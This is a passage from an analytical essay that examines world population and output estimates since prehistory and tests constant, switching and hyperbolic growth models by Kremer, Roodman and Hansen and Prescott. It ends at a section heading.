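An error in the population estimate for a single date, the year 1, could account for the early acceleration in Kremer's figures. They show population growing by 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and by 0.061 percent from then until 1500. If HYDE's estimate of 232 million for the year 1 replaces Kremer's 170 million and nothing else changes, both rates become 0.04 percent and the acceleration disappears. If the second interval runs to 1600, as it does in Kremer's presentation, the year-1 population has to be 277 million to have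 the same effect. Published estimates go up to 330 million. A commenter on Garfinkel's essay also noticed that an error of about 1.5 times in this number would be enough. Roodman's fitted exponent changes only modestly when he moves all the early figures up or down together, but that doesn't test the effect of an error at a single date in the middle.

### A theory inside the numbers

McEvedy and Jones chose a low population figure for the year 1 partly because of the curve it produced. In an explanation quoted by Guinnane, they said that a total 100 million below the one for the year 1000 brought the record closer to the “exponentially rising curve” that they believed everyone accepted as the right picture of human numbers. Economists later used the resulting series to test theories about the shape of population growth.

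Kremer saw the danger but thought it would bias the data towards the hypothesis he wanted to reject, because compilers who filled gaps with exponential curves would make growth look constant. He adds that the only theory he could detect in the atlas was one in which population jumps after a great invention and then levels off. Both points are fair, but published estimates for the year 1000 run from 253 to 345 million. If the true total for the year 1 was near the top of its range, population hardly grew for a thousand years. The low figure for the year 1 removes that standstill and makes the record look smoother, which favours both constant and accelerating growth over any account in which growth stops and starts.

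Guinnane finds other assumptions in the figures for individual countries. In McEvedy and Jones's figures, 35 percent of countries double their population between the years 1 and 1000, and Afghanistan always has half the population of Iran before 1900. Where they had no records, McEvedy and Jones often estimated how many people the local economy could support. This builds the Malthusian link between technology and population into the figures, so they can't serve as independent evidence for it.

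England is one of the few places where the atlas can be checked, because the historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield later reconstructed its population from births and deaths. The atlas implies that the population of England and Wales grew by 0.26 percent a year from 1650 to 1700, while their figures show a decline of 0.07 percent a year. For 1600 to 1650, the atlas implies annual growth of 0.32 percent and their figures show 0.5 percent. If mistakes like these were independent, many would cancel in the world total. But when the compilers applied one country's growth rate to its neighbours, they copied the mistake too, which makes the mistakes less likely to cancel.

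The atlas also rounds its figures, to the nearest 100,000 for populations below a million and to the nearest 250,000 for those between one and ten million. Its figures show Portugal's population rising 39 percent, from 900,000 in 1400 to 1.25 million in 1500, but Guinnane calculates that because of rounding alone, the actual rise could be anywhere from 19 to 58 percent. Larger populations are rounded more coarsely, so the errors depend on population size, which violates the usual assumption that they are purely random.

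### Many series, few sources

De Long wrote that it wouldn't have mattered which authority he chose for population, because they nearly all agree. The exception he gives is 5000 BCE, for which one author's estimate is about eight times the others'. Kremer found faster growth at larger populations in three data sets besides his main one, and took this as a sign that measurement error wasn't producing the result.

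The agreement offers little reassurance because, as Roodman says, the authors copied, adjusted and extended one another's figures. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that their world totals matched earlier ones largely by construction. Maddison relied heavily on their atlas for the years before 1500, and for the year 1000 he changed only 23 percent of their country figures. The HYDE team took most of its pre-1950 data from the atlas, Maddison and a history by Massimo Livi-Bacci. Our World in Data's *Population* (2024) uses HYDE's totals for the continents for years before 1800.

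The same figures reached AI forecasting through De Long, who used Kremer's population estimates. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses De Long's series to argue that history is consistent with extreme increases in growth. It calls his estimates plausible but says that it hasn't analysed them in depth. Kremer, De Long, HYDE and Our World in Data overlap so much that checking the claim against all four series perhaps amounts to using fewer than two independent sources.

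### What radiocarbon dates add

Archaeology can supply evidence that doesn't depend on any of these books. Researchers gather the radiocarbon dates for charcoal, bone and other remains from a region and count how many fall in each century. If more people leave more remains, the counts should rise and fall with the population.

Dow and Reed review regional archaeological studies of population in Europe, Peru, Australia and Tasmania, most of them about the time before farming. Several found that population stayed level for thousands of years, and some found long swings that followed the climate. On the coast of Peru, the data are compatible with slow exponential growth between 13,000 and 3,000 years ago, but rising seas may have destroyed the earliest sites, which would make growth appear where there was none. Dow and Reed conclude that growth rates before farming were typically centred on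 zero.

Garfinkel examined several archaeological data sets for the period after farming began and found that the best-grounded ones conflict at least weakly with hyperbolic growth. Regional populations often grew quickly for a while and then stopped growing. The commenter quoted above thinks population may have doubled about every 2,000 years on average over the whole period to 1 CE. That is about 0.035 percent a year, close to Kremer's long average, though it comes from a different kind of evidence.

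The same commenter doesn't trust the method when people are changing how they live. A farming village may well leave more datable material than a hunters' camp of the same size, so part of an apparent population burst at the start of farming could reflect more rubbish rather than more people. The loss of old sites also exaggerates growth. Neither bias easily explains a population that looks level, so the long periods without growth are probably more trustworthy than the bursts. However, they come from single regions, and growth in one place can offset decline in another.

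### How many observations remain

Kremer's table yields 37 growth rates, 26 of them for intervals that began before 1800. A growth rate should count as a separate observation only if the population figures at both ends have some evidence of their own. Perhaps four dates up to 1800 meet that standard. On the eve of farming, what we know of hunter-gatherers suggests a world population of a few million. Around the year 1, there are Roman and Chinese censuses. By 1500 there are tolerable estimates for much of Europe, and by 1800 there are the first modern censuses.

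The four dates up to 1800 give three growth rates: 0.037 percent a year up to the year 1, 0.061 percent up to 1500 and 0.25 percent up to 1800. The first two could be merged, since a plausible correction to the figure for the year 1 makes them equal. The table has eleven more rates after 1800, all reasonably well measured, but they cover less than two centuries and neighbouring decades have much in common.

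The period before farming adds one more observation, which hardly depends on anyone's estimates. At 0.04 percent a year, two people would become 4 million in about 36,000 years. Dow and Reed put roughly 190,000 years between the first modern humans and the first farmers, so growth can't have averaged more than 0.008 percent over that period. Even if the world had 40 million people when farming began, ten times the usual figure, the limit would rise only to 0.009 percent, and average growth from then until 1500 would still have been about 0.02 percent.

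## Why models with exogenous growth fail before 1800

In the simplest model to test, technology improves at a constant rate set outside the model. The arithmetic used to bound growth rates before farming can also be applied backward from the present, and it shows that modern growth rates can't have held for long.

World income per person in 2019 was about 24 times the $400 a year that Roodman uses for subsistence. At 2 percent growth a year, income takes about 160 years to grow that much. Steady 2 percent growth in the world average therefore can't have begun much before 1860, or people would have started out too poor to stay alive. Doubling or halving the subsistence figure moves that date by only 35 years. Population gives a looser limit. At 1 percent growth a year, two people become eight billion in about 2,200 years, so the world would have had only two people around 200 BCE, when it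 actually had something like 150 million.

Pritchett (1997), in *Divergence, Big Time*, used a floor on income per person to study how far incomes in rich and poor countries had diverged since 1870. An IMF (1996) article on the same research puts the floor at $250 a year, adjusted for purchasing power, based on five methods that include poverty lines, the cost of an adequate diet and the link between income and mortality. A country with an income of $1,000 per person in 1990, in the same dollars, can therefore have grown by at most 1.2 percent a year on average since 1870. This kind of argument is attractive because it needs almost no historical records.

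A constant growth rate lower than the modern one doesn't fit the population data either, even allowing for large errors in the early estimates. Growing from 4 million people in 10,000 BCE to 5.3 billion in 1990 requires a rate of 0.06 percent a year. At that rate, the world would have had 1.6 billion people in the year 1, which is nearly ten times Kremer's figure and four times the top of HYDE's range. For a constant rate to match both HYDE's range for the year 1 and the 1990 population, the population in 10,000 BCE would have to be under a thousand, at a time when humans already lived on every continent except Antarctica.

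### Does growth depend on population?

Kremer made the constant-rate model testable. If technology improves at a constant exogenous rate and population follows technology, then population should grow equally fast whether the world has 5 million people or 500 million. A line fitted to population growth rates against population levels should be flat, with a positive intercept. In Kremer's simplest accelerating model, where B is 1, the line should slope upward and pass through the origin.

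The table gives his results. The slope is how many percentage points annual growth rises for each extra billion people, and standard errors are in brackets.

| Intervals included | Number | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, from 1,000,000 BCE | 37 | 0.524 (0.026) | −0.002 (0.036) |
| From 200 BCE | 27 | 0.537 (0.033) | −0.032 (0.054) |
| All, with more weight on long intervals | 37 | 0.504 (0.037) | 0.0004 (0.001) |
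| From 200 BCE, weighted the same way | 27 | 0.548 (0.038) | −0.057 (0.025) |
| Evenly spaced, about 200 years each | 11 | 1.11 (0.155) | −0.190 (0.060) |

In the full sample, the slope is twenty standard errors from zero. Two of the intercepts are clearly different from zero, but both are negative, and the constant-rate model requires a positive one. The slope is steeper in the evenly spaced sample because, as Kremer's model predicts, growth accelerates over each 200-year interval. Average growth over the interval is therefore well above growth at the start, but the regression relates it to the population at the start.

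These numbers make the case look stronger than it is for the period before 1800. Eleven of the 37 intervals begin in 1800 or later, and they largely determine the fitted line because they have by far the largest populations. The same unweighted regression on the 26 earlier intervals in Kremer's table gives a slope of 0.36 with a standard error of 0.08. On the 22 intervals that began before 1600, the slope is 0.22 with a standard error of 0.10, only about two standard errors from zero. Even that greatly overstates the evidence, because the regression treats every row of the table as a separate observation.

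Kremer found the same weakness when he lengthened the sample one interval at a time. By ordinary standards, the link between population and growth is significant by 4000 BCE, disappears as the Roman Empire declines, returns around 1000, and disappears again with the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. It also fails for 1600 to 1650, when the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty cut populations at both ends of Eurasia. When long intervals are given more weight, the link holds at every date after 4000 BCE. But the longest intervals are the oldest, so this version relies heavily on guesses about hunter-gatherers.

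The regressions don't rule out constant growth from the start of farming to 1500, because a plausible correction to the figure for the year 1 would make growth constant over that period. The evidence does rule out a single growth rate for all of history. Growth averaged less than 0.01 percent before farming and more than 1 percent in the twentieth century, a difference too large for any plausible error in the data to explain.

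Roodman tested constant growth by a different method. In his equation, the constant s sets how strongly output feeds back into its own growth. If s is zero, the economy grows at a constant average rate, with random shocks. He compared how probable the record of gross world product since one million BCE is with and without that restriction, and the test rejected constant growth with a p-value that rounds to 0.000. This overstates the certainty somewhat. The test assumes that the shock in one period is unrelated to the shock in the next, and this version of his fit fails his own check of that assumption. The conclusion is surely right all the same, since the cruder arithmetic leads to it too. (Both men also estimate B, which is a much harder job than showing that growth wasn't constant.)

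### A switch from farms to factories

The obvious repair is to let the exogenous rate of technological improvement, a, change over time, but it would have to rise nearly 200-fold. In a Malthusian economy, population grows at a/γ, where γ is land's share. If γ is one third, population growth of 0.037 percent a year before the year 1 implies that a was about 0.012 percent. Modern growth in income per person of 2 percent a year, with population growing at 1 percent, requires a to be about 2.3 percent.

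*Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott 1998, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2002) gets the same effect more neatly. In its model, growth speeds up even though every exogenous rate stays constant. People can make the same good with either of two technologies, pictured as a family farm and a factory. The farm uses land (with a share of 0.3), labor and capital, while the factory uses only labor and capital. Farm technology improves by 0.09 percent a year and factory technology by 1.2 percent, and both have been available since the beginning.

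At first factory technology is so poor that nobody uses it. Everyone farms, and population grows at 0.09/0.3 = 0.3 percent a year, which is just fast enough to keep income per person constant. A factory becomes worth opening when its technology level, A_S, satisfies

A_S > (r/0.4)^0.4 × (w/0.6)^0.6

where w is the wage and r is the cost of renting a unit of capital. The right-hand side is what it would cost to make one unit of output in a factory whose technology level was 1. In the farming economy population growth keeps wages flat, and the rental cost of capital is flat too, so this threshold stays put. Factory technology keeps improving, so sooner or later it must cross the threshold. Labor and capital then move into factories, land stops holding production back, and income per person eventually grows at 1.2/0.6 = 2 percent a year. (It grows faster than technology because people also accumulate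 capital.)

The model matches several facts about England and the United States. English real wages in 1264 were about the same as their average for 1750 to 1800. For a century after 1410, the plague kept population about a third below trend, and wages were more than 50 percent above normal, as one would expect where land is scarce. Output per hour in Britain rose 22-fold between 1780 and 1989. The value of American farmland fell from 88 percent of annual output in 1870 to 9 percent in 1990, and land in the model also loses value relative to output as production shifts to factories.

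Some independent evidence also supports the idea that becoming less dependent on land mattered. In an early version of their study of English productivity, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) attributed much of the faster output growth of the Industrial Revolution to the falling importance of land, and less to faster productivity growth.

But the modeller sets the date of the switch by choosing the starting level of factory technology. If the threshold is 10, technology that starts at 1 reaches it in about 190 years, and technology that starts at 0.1 takes about 390. Nobody can measure the starting level, because an unused technology produces no output. *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events* (Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk, 2020) applied the model to English data from 1245 to 1845, with the factory series chosen so that the switch would come in 1745.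 The switch still came in 1745 when the paper removed the fall in farm productivity after the fifteenth century. This shows that population growth would have brought wages back down even without that fall, but it can't explain why factories became productive enough in the eighteenth century rather than a thousand years earlier.

Hansen and Prescott also build the history of birth rates into their model. They assume that population growth rises until living standards are twice their Malthusian level, at which point population doubles every 35 years, and then falls, reaching zero when living standards are 18 times that level. They took this pattern from data and say that they cannot explain the fall. Hansen and colleagues likewise say that they use the model to study the consequences of technological progress, while other theories try to explain the progress itself.

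The model also can't be extended very far back. Projecting backward from the 900 million people of 1800 at 0.3 percent a year leaves two people in about 4850 BCE. The later application uses a slower rate, fitted to English population between 1245 and 1745, but even that implies a world population of only about 800 in 10,000 BCE. Hansen and Prescott were modelling England and made no claim about the Stone Age. To cover the whole record, the model would need another technology, or another change of rate, around the beginning of farming.

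### When a changing rate predicts nothing

If a model's outside rate of technological improvement, a, can change any number of times, the model can fit any population series exactly. Each value of a is just the population growth rate multiplied by land's share, so Kremer's 37 growth rates need 37 values. In his table, world population stands still from 1200 to 1300, falls slightly by 1400 and then grows by 0.19 percent a year. To match this, the model must assume a century without inventions, a century in which people forgot some of what they knew, and then a recovery. The actual causes included the Mongols and the plague. The model would have fitted just as well if population had doubled in those centuries, so its fit is no evidence about why people invent things. Nor can the model be used to predict next year's rate of improvement.

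A model with a changing exogenous growth rate can be tested only if it restricts how the rate changes. It could allow only a few jumps, or make the rate rise exponentially over time. Kremer acknowledges that an exponentially rising variable can replace population in his regressions if its pace is chosen correctly, although he could think of few economic variables that had grown that way. His regressions therefore reject constant exogenous growth much more firmly than they reject exogenous growth that accelerates by itself. The longer record is evidence against an exponentially rising rate. Every tenfold increase in such a rate would take the same time, but in Roodman's series the second tenfold increase was far quicker than the first.

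The rate of improvement can also be measured without relying on guesses about world population. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870 using real wages, after allowing for the effect of plagues on the supply of workers. It finds no productivity growth before 1600, then average growth of 2 percent a *decade* until 1800 and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. This is good evidence that the rate changed, but it covers only one country, which could borrow ideas from others, and it doesn't explain why the rate changed.

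The best defence of exogenous models is that economists didn't design them to explain growth before 1800. Roodman recounts that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan built theirs in the 1950s to explain why growth in the leading economies had been fairly stable over the previous decades. They usually gave technology and labor constant growth rates as a placeholder. Davidson likewise describes growth models as tools for bounded contexts rather than universal theories. An economist estimating how more investment would affect output by 2035 doesn't need a model that also fits ancient Sumer.

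I think this defence works for short forecasts but weakens as the forecast gets longer. It is reasonable to assume that whatever has kept growth near 2 percent will continue for another decade, but a forecast for the next century depends mostly on that assumption. Accelerating models need a similar defence because they fit badly after 1900, but theirs relies on the demographic transition, a condition that people can at least check for in the past or the future. Exogenous models have no such condition, so anyone who uses one to forecast 2100 needs a reason from outside the model to expect steady growth.

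## Fitting an accelerating model and checking the fit

Growth clearly hasn't been constant, but that doesn't establish how strongly it depends on the size of the population or economy. The scale exponent B measures this dependence. B is harder to estimate reliably than published curve fits suggest, because any estimate depends on what the modeller assumes about the wars, plagues and lucky inventions that caused departures from the curve.

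### A close fit can mean very little

*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits a strict hyperbola to world output from the year 1 to 1973 and reports an R² of 0.9956, where 1 would be a perfect fit. In billions of 1990 dollars, the curve is

output in year t = 227,906 / (1987 − t)

For 1700 this gives $794 billion, twice the figure in Roodman's series, and it reaches infinity in 1987. R² is so high because it adds up squared errors in dollars, and an error of $400 billion in 1700 hardly matters beside the trillions of the twentieth century. (The paper itself prefers a different curve for output, with B = 1/2.)

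Von Foerster's group gave no margin of error for its exponent, as *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) points out. Later estimates of this exponent, which is 1/B, range from 0.7 to 1, so B ranges from 1 to about 1.4.

Any curve fits the record if we count whatever it misses as error. Even a straight line from the population in year 1 to today's population fits if we allow enormous negative errors for eighteen centuries in a row. To call that a bad fit, we need assumptions about the errors, such as how large they usually are and whether one error helps predict the next.

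The modeller also has to decide what happens after a shock. Suppose B is 1 and population is growing at 0.1 percent a year, so the model predicts that population will become infinite in 1,000 years. A plague then kills a third of the people. With fewer inventors, growth drops to 0.067 percent, and the predicted wait rises to 1,500 years. If the model is instead a fixed curve plus an error, it treats the plague as an error in one observation and predicts that population will be back on the old curve by the next.

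### Kremer's estimates

Kremer avoided that mistake by comparing growth in each interval with the actual population at its start. His equation was

population growth = constant + K·p^B + error

and he used nonlinear least squares, which picks the constant, K and B that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. In two of his four versions, long intervals count for more, because chance events average out over a long period.

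| Long intervals count for more? | Last interval begins in | B (standard error) | Durbin–Watson statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1980 | 1.03 (0.08) | 0.86 |
| Yes | 1960 | 1.22 (0.11) | 0.89 |
| No | 1980 | 1.43 (0.12) | 1.08 |
| No | 1960 | 0.91 (0.10) | 1.54 |

The published table probably swaps the last two values of B. With the coefficients printed beside it, a B of 1.43 implies that population grew 3.8 percent a year in the 1980s, about twice the actual rate. No least-squares fit that included the 1980s would overestimate growth by that much. If we swap the two values back, leaving out the two intervals after 1970 raises B in both pairs, as expected, since growth had stopped accelerating by then.

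The estimates differ by up to four standard errors depending on two observations and the choice of weights. Kremer warned that the likelihood was "fairly flat", meaning that quite different values of B fit almost equally well, and told readers to treat the estimates with caution.

The Durbin–Watson statistic is close to 2 when neighbouring errors are unrelated and falls toward 0 when they resemble each other. Kremer's values are all below 2, mostly well below, so his equation tends to be wrong in the same direction for several intervals in a row. He suspected a break around 200 BCE and also found evidence of one in 1800, though the latter only when he ended the sample in 1960.

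Roodman's deeper objection is that if Kremer's equation is right for five-year intervals, it must be wrong for ten-year ones. Kremer attaches one independent error to each interval, whether it lasts ten years or 700,000. But an unlucky first five years leaves fewer people to start the next five, which slows growth again, so the total error over ten years isn't the simple independent error that Kremer's method assumes. Kremer said in his footnotes that his weights were only approximate for this reason.

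### Letting shocks feed later growth

Roodman's solution was to shrink the interval to an instant. He borrowed the mathematics from finance, where analysts use it for interest rates and share options. His equation for output, Y, is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Here dY is the change in output over a very short time, dt. The term with s is the hyperbolic growth from the earlier sections, and δ, which is usually negative, represents wear and tear. The last term adds random shocks, where dW is a small random number drawn afresh at every instant and σ sets the size of its effect. Every shock becomes part of Y and so changes all later growth.

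The equation gives a probability for every possible level of output at any later date, given a known starting value. Roodman used maximum likelihood estimation to choose the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the recorded series most probable when each observation is predicted from the one before it.

He then tested the method on artificial data. He generated 10,000 histories from the equation with B set to 0.552, kept 36 dates from each with the same relative spacing as the real series, and estimated B from those dates alone. He discarded histories that ended with less output than they began with. The maximum likelihood estimates were right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The least squares estimates were 0.019 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.136.

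Roodman acknowledges that theory guaranteed this result, because he had generated the data from his own equation. The test is still useful because it shows how imprecise least squares can be with so few observations, even when growth is hyperbolic.

### What the fitted equation implies

Roodman released a draft of the paper in June 2020 and posted it again in May 2026, with a series that still ends in 2019. He fitted his model to four versions of the gross world product record. All four use the same figures up to 1950, except that two leave out the three observations before 10,000 BCE.

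| Series begins | Data after 1950 | B (standard error) | Median date of infinity | Chance of never reaching it | Uniformity test, p | Independence test, p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | Yearly | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 | 10^−138 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1,000,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 | 10^−43 | 0.488 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 BCE | Yearly | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 | 10^−153 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
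| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 | 10^−69 | 0.489 | 0.007 |

The dates and chances use 2019 output as their starting point, and the chances are rounded to the nearest power of ten. Roodman mildly prefers the last row. He distrusts data from before the evolution of language, which he puts at 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, because ideas could not spread so easily then. He also distrusts yearly data because booms and recessions partly reverse themselves. Output is high in a boom year and grows slowly afterward, which makes growth seem to depend less on the level of output than it does over the long run.

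Starting from the output of a million years ago, the million-year version with yearly data gives a 98 percent chance that humanity dwindles and never takes off. Roodman offers two explanations for the mismatch with what happened. We may have been lucky, since nobody would be around to do the calculation if we hadn't been, or the model may be substantially incomplete, “which surely it is”.

For population alone since 10,000 BCE, Roodman gets a B of 0.56 and a median date of 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. The date is so much later because population growth has slowed far more than output growth. This B is about half of Kremer's 1.03, and the small bias of least squares can't explain the gap. Part of the reason is probably that Roodman's data run to 2019. Another is that shocks to growth in Kremer's equation are typically the same size in every era, so the fast growth of the twentieth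 century stands out and dominates his fit. In Roodman's equation, shocks get larger as the population grows, which gives the slow early millennia more influence.

Fitting the model to income per person gives absurd results. B comes out at 1.70 for the world and 0.95 for France, which Roodman uses to represent the economic frontier. In both cases, the median history starting in 10,000 BCE reaches infinity before 6600 BCE. This happens because growth in the equation depends only on the current level of income. In his series, average income was $400 in 10,000 BCE and $453 in the year 1000, so the equation implies nearly the same growth at both dates. It can't easily reproduce income that barely changes for eleven thousand years and then takes off from almost the same level. Roodman thinks the model is a poor match for income per person anyway, since people reinvest output, not output per head.

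### Changing the data

To test the effect of errors in the ancient figures, Roodman multiplied the series by a factor that shrinks as the data improve, from about 2.7 for the oldest observations to nearly 1 for the newest. This raised B from 0.55 to 0.62 and moved the median date from 2047 to 2043. Dividing by the same factors instead lowered B to 0.49 and moved the median date to 2050.

He also tried De Long's estimates of output, which end in 2000, and cut his own series off at the same year to compare the two. His series then gave a B of 0.60, reassuringly close to the 0.52 from De Long's.

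The predicted dates are less reassuring. The median date at which the model reaches infinity was 2031 with Roodman's shortened series and 2022 with De Long's, and growth did not explode in 2022. Extending the data from 2000 to 2019 moved the date from 2031 to 2047, so infinity was still 28 years away, compared with 31 before.

None of these tests changes the population figure for just one date, and a rough calculation shows how much that could matter. For the four best-supported dates before modern censuses, Kremer gives populations of 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1, 425 million in 1500 and 900 million in 1800. A hyperbolic curve without shocks passes exactly through the first three if B is 0.2, and through the last three if B is about 1.7. With HYDE's figure of 232 million for the year 1, the two values become roughly 0 and 2.8. An estimate of 0.55 for B over the whole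 record therefore averages over periods that look very different from one another.

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) supports this. It refits population from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that growth was exponential at first and became hyperbolic only around 1700, with the fitted curve reaching infinity in 2030. Its early totals come from HYDE, which shows much less ancient acceleration than McEvedy and Jones do. Roodman had avoided HYDE because it fills gaps by interpolation, which adds data points without adding information. The disagreement about whether B was above zero before 1700 is therefore partly about which guesses at early population to use.

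### Where the fit fails

In Roodman's charts, actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories that all start in 10,000 BCE. This isn't a demanding test, because the simulated histories are extremely spread out. In a smaller set of twenty, one reaches infinity by 3000 BCE and others haven't done so by 5000 CE.

A better test checks the model's predictions one observation at a time. For each observation, Roodman used the model and the previous observation to predict the distribution of output, then found the percentile at which the actual figure fell. If the model is right, the percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, with about a tenth of them in each tenth of that range, and knowing one percentile should not help predict the next. The table's uniformity test checks for the even spread, and its independence test checks for patterns in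 the order. A p-value near zero means that results this bad would be very rare if the model were right.

All four versions fail the independence test, and the two with yearly data also fail the uniformity test. The two with data at ten-year intervals pass the uniformity test, but Roodman suspects this is only because they have fewer than 40 observations each, too few to reveal a bad fit.

When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. He repeated this for later dates, each time using only earlier data, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, three results in a row that high would happen one time in a thousand. Output since 1990 has always been at low percentiles, which means the model predicted too much.

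The preferred version, which uses the whole record, shows the same pattern. From 1870 to 1913 the economy grew by 2.1 percent a year, while the fitted equation implies typical growth of about 0.7 percent. The equation has growth rising from about 2 percent in 1960 to 4.5 percent in 2000, but actual growth slowed from 4.9 percent a year in the 1960s to 3.8 percent in the 2000s.

Long runs of errors like this suggest that the model is missing something. The nineteenth-century run could come from a sudden jump to a faster kind of growth. The demographic transition is the obvious candidate for explaining the slowdown. According to Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, it broke the link from output to labor.

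The size of the shocks is also wrong. Roodman chose the form of the chance term because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that this may distort the estimates of randomness. As a result of this choice, B controls both how fast growth accelerates and how large the shocks are. Dividing the equation by Y shows that a typical shock to the growth rate is σ·Y^(B/2). With his preferred estimates, that is about half a percentage point a year in 10,000 BCE and 10 percentage points a year in 2019. But in his data, yearly growth since 1950 has stayed between −0.7 and 7.3 percent.

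This makes the model's errors hard to detect. If shocks of 10 percentage points are normal, a decade of growth at half the expected rate is only slightly unusual, and output since 1990 looks less surprising than it should.

### Why 10^−69 is not a forecast

Roodman had hoped that adding chance to the model would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. The preferred version, however, puts the chance of avoiding it at about 10^−69. In this equation, with B positive and δ negative, an economy that avoids infinite output shrinks toward nothing, and no path levels off or settles at 2 percent growth. The dividing line is an annual output of about $70 million (a very uncertain figure), roughly a millionth of the output of 2019. Below that line, wear and tear outweighs reinvestment.

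10^−69 is roughly the chance that a long run of bad luck shrinks the world economy a million-fold. It covers only the small, independent shocks in the equation, not a single catastrophe such as a nuclear war. It also doesn't account for people having fewer children or running out of good ideas, because neither can happen in the model.

The probability that output never reaches infinity, as calculated from Roodman's equation, is also very unstable. It ranges from 10^−43 to 10^−153 across the four versions, and the standard error of the preferred estimate is nearly fifty times the estimate itself. None of this matters much in practice, because uncertainty about whether the model is right matters far more. Someone who sees a 1 percent chance that growth follows a model in which it levels off must give at least a 1 percent chance to output never reaching infinity, however small the probability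 from Roodman's equation.

The same caution applies to Roodman's margin of 16 years either side of 2047. It describes how precisely the data determine the median date if the equation is correct. His charts of possible futures add the effect of chance, but he notes that they leave out uncertainty about the model's structure.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) uses a growth equation that stops being valid near the date when it predicts infinite population. The paper starts from a model in which each person's contribution to growth rises exponentially with population, then simplifies it by assuming that the effect of population is still small. The simplified equation reaches infinity at a finite date, and close to that date it turns into von Foerster's curve. But by then population is so large that the assumption no longer holds. The exact equation would explode even sooner, but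 a different exact equation could have levelled off and still looked the same while population was small.

If growth follows an equation of this form, the data support a B above zero. All four estimates are at least ten standard errors above zero. The standard errors are too small, because they assume independent shocks and the shocks fail the test for independence, but the estimates would still be clearly above zero if the standard errors were much larger.

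Roodman's formal test compares this equation only with constant average growth, which is a weak alternative. Fitting the data better than constant growth doesn't show that smooth acceleration is a better model than a few sudden jumps, or than acceleration that later fades. To test that, someone has to model randomness just as explicitly for those alternatives and calculate how probable the same data are under each model.

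## Recovering the returns to research from population history

Suppose the scale exponent for world population really is about 0.55, as Roodman's fit implies. That number shows how growth rose with the number of people. It doesn't show how much more technology extra people produce (ψ), or whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder (φ). The Malthusian model connects these to B through land's share of production:

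B = ψ − γ(1−φ)

World population figures can supply B but not its parts. The constant in front of p^B also contains φ, but it contains g, the productivity of research, as well. Nobody has measured g separately, so any value of φ will fit if g changes to match. Kremer says as much about his own regressions. Rearranging the formula shows how much remains open:

φ = 1 − (ψ − B)/γ

| Land's share, γ | φ if ψ = 0.75 | φ if ψ = 1 | φ if ψ = 1.25 |
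|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.40 | −0.35 | −1.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.00 | −1.25 | −2.50 |
| 0.1 | −1.00 | −3.50 | −6.00 |

All nine values of φ produce the same population history. Doubling the level of technology cuts what a given number of people can add to it by about a fifth if φ is −0.35, and by more than nine tenths if φ is −3.5. Kremer calls a land share of one third generous because landlords in sharecropping contracts usually took less than half the crop and even very poor economies have work outside farming. When he adds capital to the model, he uses a land share of one tenth as an example.

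The estimate of φ varies most when land's share, γ, is small, because the model then implies very little technological change over the Malthusian past. Kremer's population figures rise 225-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1800. In the model, technology rises by a factor of 225^γ, which is about 6 if γ is 1/3 but only 1.7 if γ is 0.1. A 1.7-fold rise makes it hard to see how the level of technology affects research. Statistical error also has a larger effect when γ is small. Changing B by one standard error, 0.05, changes φ by 0.15 if γ is 1/3 and by 0.5 if γ is 0.1.

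### If people made no difference

At one extreme, population has no effect on invention, so ψ is zero. The effect of existing technology on invention must then account for all of B, so φ must equal 1 + B/γ. With γ = 1/3, this gives the φ of 4 in Kremer's counterexample if B is 1, and a φ of 2.65 if B is 0.55.

Kremer rejects this model because it doesn't fit how technology has grown in modern times. With ψ at zero, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(φ−1), so if φ is 4, the growth rate rises eightfold each time technology doubles. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without any such rise in its growth rate. He rules out every other φ above 1 on similar grounds, because growth would rise at an ever-increasing pace. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 percent a year during the nineteenth century, so it should have passed 3.5 percent in the twentieth,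 but it certainly didn't.

American data support him on the people-free model. Economists usually measure technology by total factor productivity, whose growth is the part of output growth that extra labor and capital can't account for. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes productivity growth in the United States as stable or even declining since the 1930s. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that it averaged 1.41 percent a year from 1948 to 2014. If technology had been growing at that rate in 1948 and φ were 4, it would have reached infinity 1/(3 × 0.0141) = 24 years later, in about 1972. With φ at 2.65, the date would have been 1991. Even a land share of one half, more than Kremer thinks plausible, only postpones it to about 2012.

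His argument is less convincing when φ is only slightly above 1. By 2014, American technology had reached about two and a half times its 1948 level. If φ were 1.1, that would have raised its growth rate by only about 10 percent, too little to notice among the fluctuations in the record. The argument still counts against the people-free model, which needs a much higher φ, but the upper limit on φ is less exact than Kremer suggests. He combines a limit of 1 with a B of about 1 and concludes that invention must rise at least in proportion to population. If B is 0.55, the same reasoning implies only that ψ is at least 0.55.

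A defender of the people-free model could also say that φ was about 4 until recently and has since fallen below 1. Kremer admits that data over time can't rule this out. He finds it implausible because each discovery would now have to contribute less to the next, even though science has become more systematic. His judgement is reasonable, but much of the modern evidence suggests that discoveries make further progress harder.

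### A second equation from the modern economy

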